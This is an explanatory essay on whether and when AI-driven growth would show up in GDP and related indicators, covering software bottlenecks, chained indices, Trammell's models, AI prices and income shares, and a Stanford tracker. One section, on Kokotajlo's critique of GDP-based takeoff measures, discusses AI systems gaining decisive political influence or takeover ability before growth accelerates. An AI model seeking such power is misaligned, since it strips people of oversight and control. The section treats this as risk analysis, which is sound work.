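Software development is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because AI now does so much of the coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. To release a product, somebody also has to decide what to build, check that it works and fix what doesn't. Jones makes the same point about science, where computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

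The task model can reproduce these figures with quite different values of σ. If coding output rose to 2.8 times its earlier level and everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30 percent in each of three cases: coding is half the cost of a release and σ is 0.3, coding is 36 percent of the cost and σ is 0.5, or coding is a quarter of the cost and σ is 1. With unlimited free coding, releases would rise by at most 35 percent in the first case and 56 percent in the second, but without limit in the third. We can't tell which case applies without knowing coding's share of the cost.

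The two percentages may also exaggerate the bottleneck. The 180 percent figure is the top of a range. Activity is also a poor measure of useful code, because AI tends to make code longer and, by making it easier to write, encourages experiments that nobody intends to release. A count of releases, meanwhile, misses any improvement in what each one contains.

Even a perfect measurement would cover only one industry soon after it adopted a new tool. It could show that other tasks limit the gain from faster coding today, but not whether AI will learn those tasks too, which determines whether growth is slow or fast in all three models. It also could not give the elasticity for the whole economy, where building permits, clinical trials or the number of nurses might limit output as testing and review do in software. Software releases add to GDP only through what customers pay for them or produce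 with them, so 30 percent more releases could add much less than 30 percent to the industry's output.

The order of tasks also matters, and none of the three models allows for it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) find that the gain from automation depends on both how many steps in a workflow AI can do and whether those steps are next to each other. If AI can do five steps out of ten, the firm saves little when a person has to take over after each one, but more when the five are consecutive and AI can do them in one run. They also show that gains need not grow steadily as AI improves. An improvement that automates one isolated step may be worth almost nothing, while a later one that connects two long runs of automated steps can be worth a great deal.

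## Would GDP show the change if it came?

GDP would probably rise noticeably if machines took over most of the economy's work, but the rise could come late and be much smaller than the improvement in people's lives. Closing the gaps in today's accounts would not fix this, because much of the problem comes from how real GDP adds different products together.

### A tenfold boom in a small industry

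In a chained index, real GDP growth over a short period is an average of every product's growth, weighted by what people currently spend on it:

growth of real GDP = Σ (good i's share of spending × growth in the quantity of good i)

Statisticians then multiply the growth of successive periods together, using new shares each time.

Suppose a good receives 1 percent of spending and its output grows tenfold while everything else stays the same. At the old prices, GDP rises from 100 to 99 + 10 = 109, an increase of 9 percent. In a chained index, the result depends on how the good's share of spending changes as it gets cheaper. If the share stays at 1 percent, the logarithm of GDP rises by 0.01 × ln 10 ≈ 0.023, so GDP rises by about 2.3 percent.

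| Weight given to the good | Rise in GDP |
|---|---|
| Old prices throughout | 9% |
| Chained, share stays at 1% | 2.3% |
| Chained, share falls steadily from 1% to 0.1% as output grows | 0.9% |
| Chained, share already down to 0.1% | 0.2% |

These chained figures assume that statisticians update the weights often. With yearly updates and a constant share, the Fisher index used in the US national accounts gives total growth of 2.3 percent if the tenfold growth takes ten years, but 4.9 percent if it takes one. In a very fast boom, measured growth would depend partly on when statisticians collect prices.

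Going back to fixed prices would not help. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines the oceans turning into orange juice. GDP measured at the previous year's prices would be astronomically higher, but people would gain little except free juice.

### New goods can slow measured growth

Philip Trammell, an economist who studies AI and growth, argues that even a perfectly measured chained index can fail to track prosperity. It tracks prosperity reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. Economists call the second condition homothetic preferences. Real people don't meet it, since poor families spend a larger share of their income on food than rich families do.

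In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. Extra food becomes less valuable to people who already have plenty, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. When half of all spending goes to quartets, GDP grows by 3 percent a year, and in the long run its growth falls towards 1 percent. People still have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and they also have music.

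GDP in this economy also depends on the order of events. Over fifty years, food output multiplies by 11.5. If half of spending goes to quartets throughout, GDP multiplies by only 4.4. If the musicians then stop playing, GDP falls further, even though people have as much food as they would if nobody had invented the quartet. In an October 2025 interview on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, Trammell said that, unless preferences meet strict conditions, the same starting and finishing points can produce any growth figure, depending on the path between them.

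Trammell shows that this is compatible with the fact that people in high-GDP countries generally live better. In an economy where every new invention slowed growth, richer countries would still be better off because they could buy more of whatever existed at the time. Good years would still be better than bad ones, and later centuries better than earlier ones. But we can't use these comparisons to judge which of two possible futures is better.

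Trammell gives two reasons why faster invention might slow measured growth. Researchers who work on more products have less time for each one. New products also start out expensive and scarce, so firms get less practice making them and may improve them more slowly.

He also describes a typical product life cycle. A new product has a tiny share of spending because few people can afford it, a larger share as it gets cheaper, and a small share again once people have all they want. GDP growth mostly reflects products in the middle of that cycle. If those products grow slowly, the economy can have Baumol's cost disease even when machines do all the work.

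In Trammell's most extreme model, the supply of every good eventually becomes infinite, as has nearly happened with digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*. But by then people spend nothing on that good and have moved on to newer ones that are still scarce. Measured growth in the model stays constant for ever.

In the model, a general acceleration would still show up in GDP. Measured growth is proportional to the speed at which goods become abundant, so if AI made the whole process ten times faster, GDP would grow ten times faster. Growth would stay flat only if AI multiplied the number of new products faster than it multiplied the effort going into each. That is possible, but we have no particular reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

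Trammell's median forecast is that growth will peak at about ten times today's rate, which would be obvious in GDP. This median follows from two of his estimates. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, permanently holds growth to no more than about that rate. If machines can do everything, he thinks there is still a one in four chance that growth peaks below it.

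### Machines and buildings would still count

Trammell also gives the main counterargument. If robots can make everything, including more robots, output grows as fast as the economy can build robots, and better technology speeds up that growth.

National accounts would record much of this growth as investment. How much people spend on investment depends on how much they save, even once they have enough food. If investment makes up 20 percent of spending and the output of new machines and buildings doubles every year, GDP grows by about 15 percent a year even if consumption doesn't grow. Trammell's definition of real GDP gives such growth less weight because he counts the consumption people could have if they saved nothing, while official statisticians count the new machines themselves, adjusted for price changes.

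The physical economy also has plenty of room to expand. Erdil and Besiroglu note that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If the economy grew 30 percent a year and used land no more efficiently than it does now, building over the rest would take about sixteen years. Records of construction and electricity use would show such a boom even if GDP didn't.

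Erdil and Besiroglu also consider the objection that AI won't appear in productivity statistics, and conclude that errors large enough to hide explosive growth are unlikely. Statisticians may be slow to include new products, collect data too rarely to catch a short burst of growth, or adjust badly for quality. But several studies have found that later, fuller data don't systematically raise or lower the first estimates of GDP. They also expect statistical agencies to get larger budgets and better tools as the economy grows.

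The evidence from revisions is weaker than it looks. Small revisions show that statisticians collect their data well, but if the early and late estimates use the same faulty price index, both will be wrong by the same amount. Erdil and Besiroglu also define output as what agencies would measure if they promptly included new products and collected data often enough, which assumes away two of the three problems.

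GDP is criticised for ignoring free services, but Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik estimated in 2017 that counting free content would have raised US growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. AI could provide much more for free, but it would have to provide several hundred times as much for GDP to miss ten percentage points of annual growth.

None of this rebuts Trammell's argument, which applies even if statisticians make no errors. When Erdil and Besiroglu consider people's preference for human-made goods, they use a formula in which GDP moves exactly with consumers' well-being. In that formula, output still rises eightfold even if a quarter of goods are hard to replace and only humans can make them. But the formula assumes homothetic preferences and a fixed list of goods, and Trammell drops both assumptions.

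### Decisive events before faster growth

GDP could be accurate and still change too late to serve as a warning. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the most important developments in AI could come years before world GDP accelerates. He was concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time.

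An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it might be well worth the money to a political faction. New factories take years to build, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. In a cold war, governments might keep their best systems off the market. Kokotajlo also points out that European empires controlled the oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, but world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850.

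Kokotajlo was disputing a measure that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed. By his description, Christiano calls AI's takeoff slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, so a slow takeoff would include several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme growth.

Kokotajlo thinks speed matters mainly because a slower takeoff gives people time to learn from smaller failures and take the danger seriously. Both could happen without any change in GDP. If firms took years to adopt AI, its progress might alarm everyone long before growth jumped from 3 percent a year to 300 percent. Conversely, a system that cost $10,000 per hour of thought might gain decisive influence almost at once but be too expensive to transform the economy, so output would still double in four years before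 it doubled in one.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo accepts that it might, but he replied that faster world growth might require automating perhaps 30 percent of human tasks, which is only a guess, and that these could already include the tasks that matter for a takeover. His point about delays is more convincing than his historical example, since we can't learn from one case how often political power shifts before growth does.

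Christiano's measure is easy to check, but only once output has doubled, so it is better for classifying a takeoff afterwards than for warning of one. Kokotajlo agreed that the stock-market value of leading AI companies would be a better guide than GDP. Their market value can rise before their products spread, although it can also rise because investors are too optimistic.

### When AI competes with wages

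Growth could also appear suddenly because AI's price stops falling so fast. Korinek and McKelvey expect this to happen once buyers compare the price of AI with the wages of workers it could replace. Extra AI soon loses its value when it only helps with part of a job, but once it can do the whole job, firms will pay for more of it as long as it costs less than a worker.

Suppose AI services receive 1 percent of spending and their quantity grows tenfold every year. If the price falls by 90 percent a year, spending stays the same, and AI adds about 2.3 percent to GDP each year. Now suppose the quantity still grows tenfold a year, but the price starts falling by only half each year. Spending on AI then grows fivefold a year, and AI adds about 7 percent to GDP in the first year and 33 percent in the second.

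New software could raise the value of existing chips in the same way. In 2025 an H100-equivalent rented for less than a fifth of what the average American worker earns. If new software let each chip do one person's job, firms would bid its rent up towards the average wage. AI compute's share of US income would rise from 0.7 percent to almost 4 percent with no new chips, and GDP would rise by 3 or 4 percent.

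That change would probably take several years, because firms would have to reorganise their work to use the software. The high price would not last, since wages would fall as AI workers multiplied.

### Computing's income share and rental price

In that example, computing's share of income rises more than fivefold while GDP rises by only a few percent, so the share would be much easier to notice. Bontadini and colleagues treat AI's income share and its rental price as the two main signs of how far AI has spread. In their simplest model, they are connected by

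AI income / labour income = constant × (wage / rental price of AI)^(σ−1)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. If AI's price halves relative to wages, the income ratio rises by 41 percent when σ is 1.5 and falls by 29 percent when σ is 0.5. A rising share while AI gets cheaper therefore suggests that it is replacing labour. The share could also rise because AI companies earn monopoly profits, or because investors buy chips for customers who haven't arrived yet.

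Bontadini and colleagues find that much of the recent rise in digital capital's share of income in the United States is in the industries that produce software, and that the rise elsewhere is modest. But when a bank rents computing from a cloud company, national accounts record the capital income in the cloud company's industry, even though the bank uses the machines. Counting these payments as the customers' capital costs makes the rise outside the software industry clearly larger. The adjustment can't separate AI from ordinary cloud services, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from AI.

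In the past, computing's share of income has tended to fall as computing became cheaper. Using data from nine industries in twelve countries between 1998 and 2019, Bontadini and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.39 between software and all other inputs, and 0.82 between digital capital as a whole and other inputs. The data predate today's AI systems, so these estimates don't measure how easily AI replaces workers. They do suggest that a lasting rise in computing's share across many industries would be a break with the past.

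The rental price of AI is harder to interpret. Bontadini and colleagues calculate that the price of using leading AI models, adjusted for ability, fell by 38.5 percent a year between March 2023 and March 2026. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 14 to 56 percent, because the estimate uses only 19 model releases. Korinek and McKelvey's index falls much faster, by 94 percent a year, but it tracks the cheapest model at each level of ability rather than the launch prices of leading models.

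The adjustment for capability is also questionable. Bontadini and colleagues divide each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so a model that scores 150 counts as 20 percent better than one that scores 125. The scale is largely a matter of convention, and a customer might find the higher-scoring model twice as useful or no more useful.

A falling price gives firms a stronger reason to replace labour with AI, but it doesn't show that they are doing so. If the price stopped falling while use kept growing quickly, and stayed high after any temporary shortage ended, that would be better evidence that AI was competing with labour.

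### Labour's share of income

Labour's share should fall if machines replace people faster than people find new work that machines can't do. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell called a rising capital share the most robust of the signs Nordhaus proposed. But labour's share also falls when companies gain market power or when property rents rise faster than wages. It often falls for a while during a recovery from recession too, because profits grow faster than pay.

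Labour's share of income could hold steady even while automation continued. In a simulation by Bontadini and colleagues, the price of digital capital falls by 10 percent a year. Digital capital becomes so cheap that its share of income reaches zero within thirty years, and labour's share rises. That fits the task model's prediction for an economy where people keep the bottleneck tasks.

Trammell also looks at labour's share along whole supply chains. Suppose a café sells a coffee for $5, pays $1 in wages, keeps $1 in profit and spends $3 on beans, cups and electricity. If 60 percent of that $3 eventually goes to workers at its suppliers and 40 percent to the owners of capital, then capital receives $2.20 of the $5, or 44 percent. Economists call this the network-adjusted capital share. As it approaches 100 percent, the supply chain comes closer to running without human labour.

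In October 2025, Trammell said that the figure for semiconductors had always been around 50 percent. A large increase might be an early warning, because machines would be close to making their own chips. But higher profits would also raise the figure, even if the factories employed just as many people. The detailed data on semiconductors come out only every five years, so a rapid change could go unnoticed.

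### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* combines several of these measures with others in a monthly tracker. In June 2026, seven of its twelve indicators were neutral, three gave mild evidence of a takeoff in growth and two gave strong evidence. The lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence of a takeoff.

| Indicator | June 2026 | Change that would suggest machines are replacing workers | What else could cause it |
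|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output, output per hour and TFP (three indicators) | Neutral | A lasting rise | Recovery from a recession |
| Real interest rates | Neutral | A rise | Government borrowing or central-bank policy |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | A rise | Market power or property rents |
| Network-adjusted capital share, in electronics and in the highest industry (two indicators) | Neutral | A rise towards 100% | Higher profit margins |
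| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | A rise | Firms buying ahead of demand |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | A rise | Weak investment in other research |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | A rise | A shift from manufacturing to services |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | A rise | Cold winters or growth in heavy industry |
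| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | A rise | Electric cars, heat pumps or hot summers |

To classify an indicator, the lab estimates its trend and normal fluctuations, usually from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates the values that would be likely if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level. If the indicator's average over a year is higher than 80 percent of the simulated values, the lab calls this mild evidence, and if it is higher than 95 percent, strong evidence. Five of the twelve indicators give at least mild evidence, compared with the two or three we would expect by chance if nothing had changed since 2010.

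The two strong readings need not have anything to do with recent AI. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital had both been rising for years before the present AI boom. Because the lab compares them with 2010, a long, steady rise counts as evidence even if it hasn't sped up. The lab does this deliberately, since a trend that continues for long enough could eventually transform the economy. Information-processing equipment has only returned to the share it had in the early 2000s, before modern AI.

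Most of the indicators would change only after machines had started to replace workers on a large scale. Interest rates could rise earlier, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they want a higher return. In June 2026, real rates were higher than usual but still within their historical range. A further rise would be stronger evidence if computing's income share and the network-adjusted capital shares rose too, since government borrowing can raise interest rates but wouldn't normally raise those shares.
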